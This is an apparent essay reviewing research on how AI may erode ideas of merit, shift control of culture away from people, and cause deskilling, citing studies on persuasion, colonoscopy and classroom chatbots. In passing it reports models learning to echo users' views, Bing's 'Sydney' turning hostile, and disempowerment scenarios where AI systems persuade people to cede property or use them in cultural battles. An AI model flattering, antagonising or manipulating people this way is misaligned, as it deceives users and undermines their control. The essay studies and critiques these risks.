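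The argument therefore depends on whether people who cannot tell who did something eventually stop caring. The editors suggest this could happen if children who grow up with constant offers of help from machines come to see writing their own essays as a harmless hobby, as people now see using a typewriter. That is a reasonable guess about habits, but people often respond to undetectable cheating by trying harder to detect it. For decades, professional cyclists took drugs that tests could not reliably catch, but people still thought it made sense to ask who had really won. The authorities brought in better tests, and in 2012 they stripped Lance Armstrong of his seven Tour de France titles.

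The typewriter comparison also proves less than the editors want. Few people use typewriters, but everyone understands what it means to type a letter on one. If writing one's own essays became like using a typewriter, most people would still understand the activity they had given up, and a teacher could praise the few who kept it up.

### Calculators, ghostwriters and cameras

Earlier technologies and customs also made it harder to say who had done what. Before electronic calculators, a clerk who could add long columns quickly and accurately had a skill worth paying for. Hardly anyone would now praise an adult for it, but teachers continued to praise pupils for setting up a problem correctly or finding a proof. In England, the GCSE mathematics exam, taken at sixteen, still includes a paper without calculators.

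Ghostwriters are a closer parallel, because they produce whole texts for other people to sign. John F. Kennedy won a Pulitzer Prize in 1957 for *Profiles in Courage*. When a columnist said on television that someone else had written it, Kennedy's lawyer demanded and got a retraction. His aide Ted Sorensen later acknowledged that he had drafted most of the chapters. The dispute made sense only because people thought the prize should go to whoever did the work. But people accept that presidents have speechwriters, since they treat a speech as a commitment by the person who gives it. People seem able to hold two standards of authorship and know roughly when each applies.

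Photography took over much of the trade in painted likenesses, but people went on judging painters by other qualities. In all these cases, when a concept came under strain, people applied it to something else instead of abandoning it. This is the best evidence against the editors' prediction.

They could answer that, in the past, teachers could always find something else to praise. A calculator could not choose the problem, and ghostwriters were too expensive for schoolchildren. Current AI systems write the essay, pick the topic and suggest improvements, and most students can afford them. If teachers start to praise students for good prompts, a later model may need only a vague one. This serious difference makes the historical record less reassuring, but it shows only that people may run out of tasks that machines do badly. They could still decide to praise a student for an essay that a machine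 would have written better, as they already praise runners who are slower than cars. Whether such an achievement would be worth as much as before is a separate question from whether anyone could understand it.

The editors' most striking example is romantic love. They ask what would remain of it if a model could write a declaration of love from a couple's old messages, and we could no longer explain why it matters that the words come from the person declaring it. Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac* (1897) is about this kind of substitution. Roxane falls in love with the letters that Cyrano writes for handsome, tongue-tied Christian, and Christian is miserable when he realises that she loves the writer. Audiences have easily understood why. Viewers saw a similar problem in 2024, when Google advertised Gemini with a father who asks it to help his small daughter write a fan letter to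 an Olympic hurdler. So many objected that a child's letter should come from the child that Google took the advertisement off the air.

### How people give credit now

Experiments on credit for AI-assisted work found a similar pattern. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with about 4,400 people. Participants expected colleagues to think less of them for using AI. People who read descriptions of employees indeed rated those who had help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who had help from elsewhere. The penalty shrank when AI was clearly useful for the job.

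In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (2025), He, Houde and Weisz asked 155 knowledge workers how much credit a writing partner should get for different contributions. Participants distinguished between kinds and amounts of work and cared who had taken the initiative. They also gave an AI partner less credit than a human one for the same contribution, and thought it important to disclose AI involvement. In *Credit and blame for AI-generated content* (2024), Earp and colleagues surveyed about 1,800 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants generally gave a user more credit for a useful text if the model had been trained on the user's own earlier writing, which suggests that they still cared where a text came from.

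These results are evidence against the idea that merit and authorship are already losing their meaning. The penalty for using AI suggests that people still apply the concept of merit, perhaps too strictly. But almost every adult in these studies learned to write before chatbots existed, and the editors' prediction is about people who did not. One finding by Reif and colleagues gives that prediction a little support. In a hiring exercise, managers who rarely used AI preferred candidates who did not use it, while managers who used it often preferred candidates who did. The penalty may well disappear as more people use AI, but its disappearance would be hard to interpret, because managers who prefer AI users may simply regard skill with AI as another kind of merit. Better evidence would come from asking teenagers every few years whether a classmate deserves praise for an essay that a machine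 wrote.

### Whether modern societies are as exposed as the Crow

The editors concede that modern societies have far less coherent beliefs and practices than the Crow had in Plenty Coups's youth. In his review, Taylor illustrates why this matters by imagining a computer designer, a champion footballer and a virtuoso violinist whose whole fields suddenly vanish. Each would suffer a serious loss but could still be a spouse, earn money, or work for a church or a political movement. A Crow warrior had no other career to turn to, and even fatherhood lost much of its sense when he had no warrior's skills to pass on.

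The editors reply that a pluralist society still shares some concepts, and that merit is one of them because free people need a way to judge what others do with their freedom. That is true, but merit comes in many kinds. We admire a nurse for her patience and a neighbour for looking after his father, and a chatbot's essays do not make either judgement harder. The judgements at risk are those about work that someone can hand in as text, code, images or sound. Such work is a large part of life for students, writers and many office workers. Because AI affects many of these occupations at once, Taylor's violinist might find that several of her alternatives had also changed, though she would still have far more left than the warrior did.

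Taylor also observes that modern people have learned to admire those who can "reinvent" themselves, which makes them slow to notice what others lose when a way of life ends. If he is right, a society could adapt well to AI and still be a poor judge of what it had lost by adapting.

A more basic flaw in the comparison is that the Crow were forced to change, while people who use a chatbot mostly choose to. Smallpox and cholera had already weakened the Crow when the government banned their wars, stopped them hunting in the old way and made them live somewhere else. People take up chatbots one task at a time, and many like using them. The choice is not always free, since a student who writes her own essays may get lower marks than classmates who do not. But unlike the Crow, who could not vote to end the reservation, a school can remove that pressure by changing how it sets and marks work.

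The editors partly accept this. They say that Plenty Coups could not stop or even slow the devastation, that things "have not yet come to such a pass" with AI, and that people should listen to those who find AI enjoyable or stimulating. They recommend places for reading, writing and talking without it, such as the technology-free reading groups for adults in the Catskill Mountains of New York. These proposals are sensible, but we can adopt them largely because our position is unlike the Crow's. The Crow also lacked the concepts to foresee what was coming, as the editors point out, while the editors can describe in some detail what they fear losing.

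### The faculties behind shared concepts

The editors think the prospect with AI is worse in one respect, however, because the Crow lost their practices but kept their ability to think about the loss. As a boy, Plenty Coups had a dream that seemed to foretell the end of the old life and advised him to be like the chickadee, a small bird that listens and learns from others. He later used the dream to persuade his people to settle as farmers and work warily with the government. Sitting Bull, the Sioux leader, thought this dishonourable. Plenty Coups also urged young Crow to go to university so that white people could never oppress them again. Crow delegations to Washington managed to keep large territories. Lear argues that Plenty Coups gave courage a new meaning, no longer tied to the battlefield. He calls the attitude behind this *radical hope*, the hope for something good that one does not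 yet have the concepts to understand.

Plenty Coups needed imagination and practical judgement to do this. The editors argue that some technology founders want to leave these faculties behind, along with intellect, when they talk about merging people with machines. People who had lost them could not invent a new idea of merit to replace the old one, so the editors doubt that they could have even radical hope. They therefore reject the comfortable view that AI is just another case of one way of life being replaced by a better one.

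If AI did weaken these faculties in most people, the editors would be right that this was worse than losing any particular concept. But their evidence is the ambitions of a few founders, which don't show that ordinary users are becoming less able to imagine or reason. A student could stop writing essays and still argue with her friends about what is fair. To support the claim about most people, the editors would need to show that people who hand their writing and decisions to machines get worse at thinking for themselves and don't make up for it elsewhere in their lives.

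## When people no longer make and choose their culture

A people could keep its imagination and judgement and still lose control of its culture, if machines wrote most of its songs, stories and laws and decided which of them spread. The best-known version of this fear is an essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, which first appeared in The Economist in April 2023. Harari argues that nearly all culture consists of language. People created human rights and gods by telling stories and writing texts. He says the same of money, most of which is now digital records whose value depends on what bankers and finance ministers tell us. He concludes that a machine that uses language better than the average person can influence law, money and religion. Print and radio only spread people's ideas, whereas AI can produce new ones. Harari expects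 AI to imitate human culture at first and then move away from it, until people are "living inside the dreams of an alien intelligence".

Harari suggests several ways this could happen. A cult might form around texts that a machine wrote, as the followers of QAnon gathered around anonymous posts online. People might get all their news and shopping advice from a single AI adviser. They might also grow fond of a chatbot and let it change their minds. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, lost his job after publicly claiming that its chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Harari asks what else people would do for a machine if they will risk a good job for it.

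The essay makes a good case that AI could write scriptures and laws, but it does not explain why people would adopt them, or why they would be worse than what human storytellers have produced. Harari's own examples of gifted storytellers include the fraudsters Bernie Madoff and Elizabeth Holmes. Money also rests on more than stories, since a shop accepts a banknote partly because the tax office does. An AI could write a persuasive case for a new currency, but people would still have to accept it as payment. Harari needs to explain how some cultural products spread while others die out, and what AI changes in that process.

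### Where machines enter

*Machine Culture*, by Brinkmann and colleagues, examines AI's role in cultural variation, transmission and selection. Its best example of new variation is the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly thanks to a move that it calculated a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games, playing 4.9 million against itself in three days. Professional play had hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, but it improved sharply after AlphaGo's victory. Professionals copied some of the program's moves and also found others that neither they nor AlphaGo had played before.

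A chatbot could help people pass on a dying language, but it also reproduces the biases of its training text and has little information about communities that have written little. Selection happens at several points. Websites usually design their ranking algorithms to keep people on the site, which tends to favour posts that cause outrage. People also select among machines, by buying one chatbot rather than another or by rating answers that developers then use in training. But raters like to hear their own opinions, and some models have learned to repeat users' views back to them. Later models also learn from text that earlier ones wrote, so machines increasingly affect what other machines pass on, and culture could lose variety as a result.

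*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether people would keep a machine's invention after the machine had gone. The 1,155 paid participants looked for routes through networks whose links gained or lost them points. The best strategy was to accept early losses, which people are reluctant to do, in order to reach links worth 400 points each. A program found it within five minutes. There were 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players, and in half of them three of the first eight players were machines. Later players saw the scores of some of their predecessors and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a machine. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people were still using the strategy in the last generation. Only one of the 15 all-human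 populations found it.

Nearly 87% of learners chose the highest scorer they could see. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*, had a less lasting result. People imitated an AI's better solution, but later learners did not take it up. In the newer experiment, people did the choosing and mostly chose well because every strategy came with a score. Religions and political ideas don't have scores, so people often have to judge them by who else believes them or how well somebody argues for them.

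### Why culture has needed people

*Machine Culture* says AI could do good or harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is reason to expect harm, because the economy, culture and the state have served people tolerably well only while they needed people to keep them going, and AI could remove that need.

The argument about culture starts with competition between ideas and customs. A recipe or a way of settling quarrels often spreads because the communities that use it do well. A harmful custom can also spread by frightening people or appealing to their weaknesses, but the damage it can do to them is limited because it needs people to carry it on. The Shakers, a Christian sect, forbade sex, so they could gain new members only by converting adults and taking in orphans. They had several thousand members in the United States in the mid-nineteenth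 century and have only a handful now. Kulveit and colleagues say this limit has protected people only imperfectly.

People also steer culture on purpose, for example when they teach, write reviews or take down abusive posts. They also pay for culture. According to the paper's chapter on the economy, consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product, and consumers have money to spend mainly because they work. A film studio therefore has to please people who earn wages. If AI did most of the work and governments did not share out the proceeds, the studio would have less reason to care what those people liked.

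Unlike the printing press, AI could eventually take over every role in culture, including that of the audience. The paper gives several reasons why people might let it:

- Chatbots offer patience, affection and tutoring that most people cannot get from others whenever they want.
- AI can make songs and stories cheaply and fit them to one person's taste, even when the best human work is better.
- Once friends and colleagues do much of their talking and reading through AI, anyone who refuses to use it misses out.
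- Societies take years to learn how to resist new dangers, as they did with spam and online radicalisation, and AI will produce subtler ones.

As this happens, the argument goes, selection begins to favour whatever AI systems can easily understand and pass on. The paper's early example is Sydney, the name that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes gave itself in early 2023, when its replies became moody, defensive and occasionally hostile. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the reports ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1, took on the same manner after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and the example supports the argument only in part. People spread it because they found it funny or alarming, and companies now adjust their chatbots to prevent its return, so people still did much of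 the selecting.

Even if human taste continued to decide what spreads, AI systems could try out slogans, games and conspiracy theories much faster than people could learn to resist them. The paper also raises the concern that AI systems would displace customs that developed over centuries to balance competing interests.

### How it could end

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, human culture does better than ever but matters less. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have new tools and wider audiences while their cultures remain marginal in the states they live in. AI systems would make most entertainment and teaching material, though still for people to use. Human writers would work in niches or direct AI systems, and might write partly for AI readers, much as people now write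 headlines for algorithms. Kulveit and colleagues do not call this obviously bad in itself, but they think people would be less able to stop culture from drifting in harmful directions.

Being surrounded by a much larger culture need not harm a civilisation. Many Indigenous communities in this position understand, use, renew and teach their own culture. Where they cannot, it is often because governments took their land and put their children in boarding schools, rather than because the larger culture grew.

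Absolute disempowerment could take two forms. Culture might develop so fast that people could no longer understand or take part in it, which is close to the machine-run country. Or culture might come to harm people. Networks of AI systems could use them as a resource in cultural battles they barely understood, and an ideology that would once have died with its followers could survive without them. AI-made entertainment could also become so absorbing that it overrode people's judgement. The paper presents these outcomes as possible, but doesn't forecast them or give probabilities. They depend on AI replacing people both as makers of culture and as its audience.

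### What people listen to and read

The share of culture made by AI has grown quickly. Deezer, a French music-streaming company, said in November 2025 that it was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 34% of all new music delivered to it, up from about 10% that January. In October 2025, the marketing firm Graphite reported on 65,000 English-language web articles published since 2020. Its detection software classified about half of the newest ones as AI-written. Such software makes mistakes and is of limited use for articles that people and machines wrote together.

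Audiences have been slower to turn to AI-made work. AI tracks on Deezer attracted only about 0.5% of streams, and Graphite found that people had written 86% of the articles that appeared in Google's search results. Machines can make a third of new music while people hardly listen to any of it. These figures come from two companies and are nearly a year old, so the audience may have grown since. They also leave out the many hours people spend reading chatbots' answers.

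Deezer also judged that up to 70% of the streams of AI tracks were fraudulent. Fraudsters upload machine-made songs and have bots play them to collect royalties, which are paid from human subscribers' fees. This is a small but real case of machines making culture for other machines at people's expense. It is weak evidence that selection is escaping human control, though, because people set up the fraud for money, and Deezer says it withholds royalties on the streams it catches.

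### How well AI persuades

Letting people choose their own culture is less of a safeguard if AI can easily change what they want. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

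Ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points, and the best performers from a tournament with over 1,000 entrants moved it by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 after helping to choose the topics and spending about eight paid hours on research. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the human groups. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

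The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The debaters used more facts afterwards but improved by only about one point, which could have been chance. The AI's advantage seems to come from how fast it supplies information. Debaters typically took a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced nearly 300 almost at once. When the researchers made it write at about human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

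These experiments were large and careful, but they measured attitudes immediately after a single text conversation. A canvasser might do better on a doorstep. People also chose the positions and told the AI to argue for them, so the results are better evidence of what people could do with AI than of what happens to culture that nobody directs. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that campaigns with access to the best systems could beat rivals who have stronger arguments. If the advantage lies in supplying information quickly, voters could partly protect themselves by asking their own AI for the other side, but human debaters would then have no part in the argument.

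### The Xhosa prophecy

Kulveit illustrated the selection argument in an essay, *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, had a vision and prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise, bring better cattle and drive out the British. A disease was already killing the herds, which made the prophecy easier to believe. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. The survivors had to ask the colonists for help. Kulveit argues that nobody believes the prophecy today because it destroyed the community that believed it.

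Kulveit compares harmful ideas to germs. A germ that kills people too quickly has trouble spreading among them, but one that lives mainly in another species can keep spreading however deadly it is to people. Similarly, an idea that circulated mainly among AI systems could spread even if it were disastrous for people. Kulveit thinks self-destruction like that of the Xhosa is less likely than ideas that persuade people to spend money and effort spreading them through AI. He gives a harmless example of how machines can keep an odd idea going. In 2024 Google's AI suggested putting glue in pizza sauce, which it had got from an old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing the article.

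The history fits his explanation less well than he suggests. Most Xhosa survived, and a minority had refused to kill their cattle. The prophecy lost its hold largely because the promised day came and the dead did not rise. The survivors' ability to compare a claim with what happened protected them from believing it again, and AI does not by itself take that ability away. One reader of the essay points out that this protection is weakest when everyone adopts an idea at once or when the harm takes decades to appear, because people then get no warning from watching a small group adopt the idea and suffer for it.

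Other readers object that the argument predicts harm that has not happened. There are now more than nine million Xhosa, yet most of the world's ideas have never needed them in order to spread. If ideas became harmful to people they did not depend on, the world's culture should have become deadly to the Xhosa long ago. At most, an idea's effect on such people would make no difference to whether it spread. Kulveit can accept this, because he claims only that nothing would stop a harmful idea from spreading. But then a culture running on AI might merely be strange, favouring whatever phrases and stories models tend to repeat, with no tendency to enrich AI systems or hurt anybody.

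The same reader also doubts that the old limit did much. People in China took poisonous elixirs of immortality for centuries, and handwashing caught on only recently, because people did not connect the effects with the causes. If harmful customs have always been able to last that long, losing the limit would change less than Kulveit fears.

Social media is a rough test of this threat, because it already spreads ideas whether or not the people who believe them are sensible or successful, and civilisation has survived. One reader concludes that mild versions of the threat are likely, but guesses that the chance of an existentially bad version is about 10%, assuming that people have trustworthy AI advisers. The reader acknowledges that the test is imperfect, because until recently people had to write the posts.

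Tom Davidson, a researcher quoted by another reader, makes the most practical objection. He expects people to remain the main audience for culture and to own great wealth. Since people strongly prefer not to die, they would not pay for a culture that promoted their deaths, and producers would make what people paid for. Kulveit answers that wealth would not protect people, because culture helps to set what they want. If the Xhosa had held a vote, he writes, they would have voted to kill the cattle. People might come to believe that AI systems are humanity's rightful heirs and give them their property, and might think of this as moral progress.

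Davidson is right that the audience's money is a powerful check, and the small share of AI music in Deezer's streams suggests that it still works. Kulveit is also right that persuasion can get round this check, and the findings of Hackenburg and colleagues give him some support. But moving someone a dozen points on a policy question is much easier than persuading most of humanity to give up its property, particularly if other people are using their own AI systems to argue against it.

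Other researchers question whether selection explains as much as both sides assume. In *Culture without copying or selection*, Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021) argue that people can produce and maintain a tradition by changing what they hear in similar ways. If ten people half-remember a ghost story, most may fill the gap with the same twist because they expect it in a ghost story. On this view, human culture has suited human minds partly because people reshaped it each time they passed it on, and not only because harmful customs died with their followers. This weakens Kulveit's account of the past, but it is another reason to care who does the retelling, because a chatbot would fill the gap with whatever twist its training had made likely.

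### Print, markets and bureaucracies

Farrell and colleagues take a calmer view, comparing large models to print, markets and bureaucracies. A baker can learn from the market price that wheat is scarce without knowing about the weather in Ukraine. An official can use census categories to plan schools for families he will never meet. Prices and categories both work by leaving things out, and sometimes what they leave out matters. Before 2008, for example, central banks watched a few key figures and missed the growing trouble in housing. A large model is a similar summary of what people have written, with similar gaps.

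This comparison suggests two replies to the selection argument. One is that such technologies are useless without people who notice things, form new beliefs and set new goals. A model depends on libraries, the web, paid raters and millions of users, so it cannot make culture independent of people. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without records of human games, is a counterexample, but a narrow one, because the rules of Go determine who has won. No such rules determine whether a song or a law is good, and so far developers have had to rely on people to judge songs. The reply is strong as long as that continues, but it would fail if AI systems increasingly judged one another's work and companies could make money without a human audience.

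The other reply is that people learned to restrain print and markets, which also spread lies, wiped out local customs and concentrated power. They created libel laws and peer review for print, and deposit insurance and securities regulators for finance. Farrell and colleagues stress that building these institutions took long effort by people inside and outside the systems. Many of those people had influence because the systems needed them. Printers could strike, depositors could take their money out and soldiers could demand the vote. Kulveit and colleagues predict that people would lose this influence. The precedents are therefore reassuring about AI that still depends on human work and money, but much less so about AI that does not.

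Showing that large models are not agents with aims of their own also does little to answer the selection argument, which doesn't depend on their being agents. A market has no intentions, yet it can put a village's weavers out of work. In *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi accept that markets and bureaucracies have displaced older and more intimate ways of living together, and that they are often indifferent to the people in them and sometimes hostile. They cite Mao's China, where officials exaggerated their harvests, the central government took grain accordingly, and more than 30 million people starved. Kulveit and colleagues could add that even a government like that eventually needs farmers to stay alive. Guilbeault and colleagues, who discuss *Machine Culture* alongside the paper by Farrell and colleagues, expect AI to bring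 new kinds of cultural change as well as speed up existing ones.

Farrell and colleagues improve on the selection argument by asking who benefits. Writers and publishers need each other, but each side wants the other to cost less, and the owners of a few large models are unusually well placed to win that contest. Much of what looks like machines taking over culture may therefore be some people taking it over from others. For example, if a streaming company fills its playlists with machine-made tracks to avoid paying musicians, the musicians have lost out to the company's managers. Governments have long experience of regulating managers.

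## When skills and knowledge are no longer passed on

Musicians who lose royalties to machine-made tracks can still play, and a regulator could get them their money back. A regulator could do much less if young people stopped learning to play because machines made music more cheaply. In forty years there might be nobody left to teach those who wanted to start again. Even if the scores, recordings and teaching videos all survived, they would keep the skill alive only if somebody could still use them.

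Nobody can now read rongorongo, a script found on about two dozen wooden objects from Easter Island, because slave raids in the 1860s and the epidemics that followed killed most of the islanders who might have known how. Even a readable record can leave out something essential. From the 1970s to 1989, a plant in Tennessee made a secret material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank. When the US government wanted more around 2000, it had kept few records and most of the staff had gone. Engineers rebuilt the process, but at first the product was no good because they purified an ingredient more thoroughly than their predecessors had, removing an impurity that the process depended on. The original staff did not know the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded that it did.

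An AI system is a better archive than a library because it can read the records, answer questions about them and often do the task itself, but people still need some skill to benefit from it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on doctors who use AI and includes one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now old and the cases were written exercises, but the doctors gained almost nothing from having a very good source at hand.

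An AI system that could teach a skill to anyone who asks also makes the skill less necessary to learn. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill, in a person or a profession, because a machine now does the task. A civilisation could survive a good deal of deskilling if the next generation relearned the skills, so the effect on learners matters more than the effect on people who are already trained.

### How a population loses a skill

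Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) presents the best-known model of such losses, which he developed to explain the archaeology of Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. People 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and sewn bark canoes. The Tasmanians' ancestors had also made bone tools. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers 7,000 years old, and fifteen to one in layers 4,000 years old. They found no bone tools in layers from the last 3,500 years or so. Cold does not explain the small toolkit, since the people of Tierra del Fuego lived further south and had bows, fishing nets, harpoons and sewn clothes.

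Henrich's explanation is that there were too few people to learn from. In his model, each of *N* learners tries to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Most of them do worse than their teacher, typically by an amount *α*. Their results also vary, by an amount *β*, so a few learners surpass the teacher through luck or a good idea, and the next generation copies the best of these. From one generation to the next,

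change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where ln N is the natural logarithm of *N*, and 0.577 is a constant that comes from the lopsided curve Henrich used for learners' results. Numbers help because the best person in a large group usually stands further above the average than the best person in a small one. Average skill rises if this advantage outweighs what learners lose in copying.

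Suppose a skill is hard enough to copy that *α* is seven times *β*. The two effects then balance when ln *N* = 7 − 0.577 = 6.423, so *N* is about 616. With 5,000 learners, average skill rises by about 2.1*β* per generation. If the number of learners falls to 500, average skill drops by about 0.2*β* per generation. This decline is small compared with the ordinary differences between learners, so people might not notice it for a long time.

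An easier skill has a smaller *α* and survives with fewer learners. Henrich thinks this is why Tasmanian stone tools improved slightly while bone tools disappeared. For comparison, he describes the bone-tipped arrows of Tierra del Fuego. Making one took 14 steps and seven different tools, and small errors could ruin it.

AI could change all three quantities. If machines did most of a profession's work, fewer people would train for it, and *N* would fall. But an AI tutor that corrected mistakes as they happened would reduce *α*. With 500 learners, the decline stops if the ratio of *α* to *β* falls from 7 to just under 6.79, so a tutor that cut copying losses by a little over 3% would be enough. If the ratio fell to 6, average skill would rise by about 0.8*β* per generation.

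A tutor could also do harm by reducing *β*. Learners who all had the same tutor might make the same guesses and mistakes, so fewer of them would do unexpectedly well. If *α* fell by 10% and *β* by 20%, the break-even number would rise from 616 to about 1,480, and the 500 learners would lose skill about four times as fast as they did without a tutor.

Henrich's model is too pessimistic in one respect for a world with AI tutors. In the model, losses build up because each generation copies the last one, errors included. If every generation learned instead from a machine whose skill did not decline, each would start from the same place. With *α* at seven times *β*, people's average skill would settle about 6.4*β* below the tutor's, however few learners there were. This assumes that people keep learning, because the formula takes the number of learners as given. It does not explain why anyone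 would spend years learning a job from a tutor that could do it in seconds.

### Doubts about Tasmania

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject the model both as a theory and as an explanation of what happened in Tasmania. Several studies of small societies have found that children learn mainly from their parents, not from the best toolmaker in the group. In simulations where learners copy only a parent, or do whatever most people do, population size has no consistent effect on skill. Henrich had partly anticipated this objection by showing that if learners copy a parent most of the time and the best person the rest of the time, skill changes more slowly but the break-even population size stays the same. So the dispute is largely about whether people in such societies ever seek out the most skilled person to learn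 from.

The critics also point out that people can make up for a shortage of gifted teachers by practising more. People also don't have to give up a technique just because they have got worse at it. A village that once caught 100 fish a day with nets and now catches 90 might sensibly keep its nets.

They also read the Tasmanian evidence differently. The only artefact that Tasmanians certainly stopped making is the bone point, which was easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. They went on weaving baskets, building bark canoes and performing long songs and dances, which are all harder to learn. If the model were right, Tasmanians should have lost these harder skills first.

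Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies of other peoples that tested population size alongside a rival explanation. Only two supported Henrich's prediction, and both looked at people who produced their own food. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), one of the two, compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. Mark Collard, who led that study, later co-wrote the critique. *Expanding the causal menu* describes surveys in which the risk of running out of food predicts hunter-gatherers' toolkits better than population density does.

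This is a serious problem for the model as an account of prehistory. It is less of a problem for surgery or mathematics, where students compete for places with the best teachers, much as Henrich assumed. But the point about practice also applies to modern professions. A few hundred specialists who do a difficult operation every week may preserve the skill better than thousands who do it once a year. If so, the number of learners matters less than how much of the work they do themselves, and AI could reduce the amount they do even in a profession that is still recruiting.

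### Doctors and pupils who use AI

The most discussed evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark anything suspicious on the video with a box. In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They looked at colonoscopies the doctors did without AI, and compared those from the three months before the centres introduced it with those from the three months after, when the doctors were using it for other patients.

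HMP Global Learning Network reported that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the fall was real, then in roughly one patient in 17 the doctors missed an adenoma they would have found a few months earlier.

But the study had no group of doctors who never used AI, so another change at the same time could explain the result. Sánchez treats the finding as a signal that needs further testing. The doctors may have lost a skill, or they may just have been paying less attention when the box was missing, in which case they might soon recover.

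Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, measured how often 13 Norwegian doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The study covered 5,013 colonoscopies. Among the seven fairly inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the last rate was no better or worse than the first. The six experienced doctors' rate hardly changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

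Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline might have worn off once they stopped using AI. That would fit both studies, but so would other explanations. The experienced Norwegians got no benefit from AI, and some found its alerts annoying, so they may never have come to rely on it. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase, too few to detect a modest change. A longer Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection held up over three years, and an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss.

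All of these doctors had learned to do colonoscopies without AI. Even the inexperienced Norwegians had done at least 100 before the study began. The people who matter most for a civilisation are those who learn with AI from the start, but there is much less evidence about them. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) is a retrospective study of six doctors, in which those who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality. This is the opposite of deskilling, but with only six doctors, the difference could easily be due to the individuals rather than their training.

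The best evidence on learners is a randomised trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school, which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Pupils practised mathematics problems in class, some with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 and others with only their books and notes. They then sat an exam on the same material without help. Pupils with the chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those with only books and notes, but 17% lower in the exam. Many had asked the chatbot for the answers, and they did not realise that they had learned less.

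A third group used a tutor version of the chatbot, which teachers had helped to design. It was given the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and was told to offer hints without revealing the answer. These pupils scored 127% higher in the practice sessions than those who had no AI, and about the same in the exam. In Henrich's terms, the ordinary chatbot raised *α* and the tutor left it roughly unchanged. So a fairly simple change removed most of the harm, but the trial gives no evidence that tutors will reduce *α*. Newer tutors may do so, since GPT-4 made frequent mistakes in mathematics that newer systems do not.

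The trial covered a few lessons in one school, so it cannot show what happens to pupils who have had a chatbot since they were six. None of these studies followed a skill from teacher to pupil either. Researchers could do so by having doctors who trained with AI teach a second group, who would then teach a third, as Brinkmann and colleagues did with players of their network game. A rough version of this experiment will take place in hospitals anyway as today's doctors retire, so it would be worth recording how well their successors do without AI.

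### How sensible choices could shrink what everyone knows

The Turkish pupils relied on the chatbot more than was good for them. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) argues that a society could lose knowledge even if nobody made that mistake. Its model distinguishes general knowledge, which is useful to everybody (such as how diseases work), from context-specific knowledge, which concerns one case (such as a particular patient's symptoms). A good decision needs both, and the model assumes that specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge.

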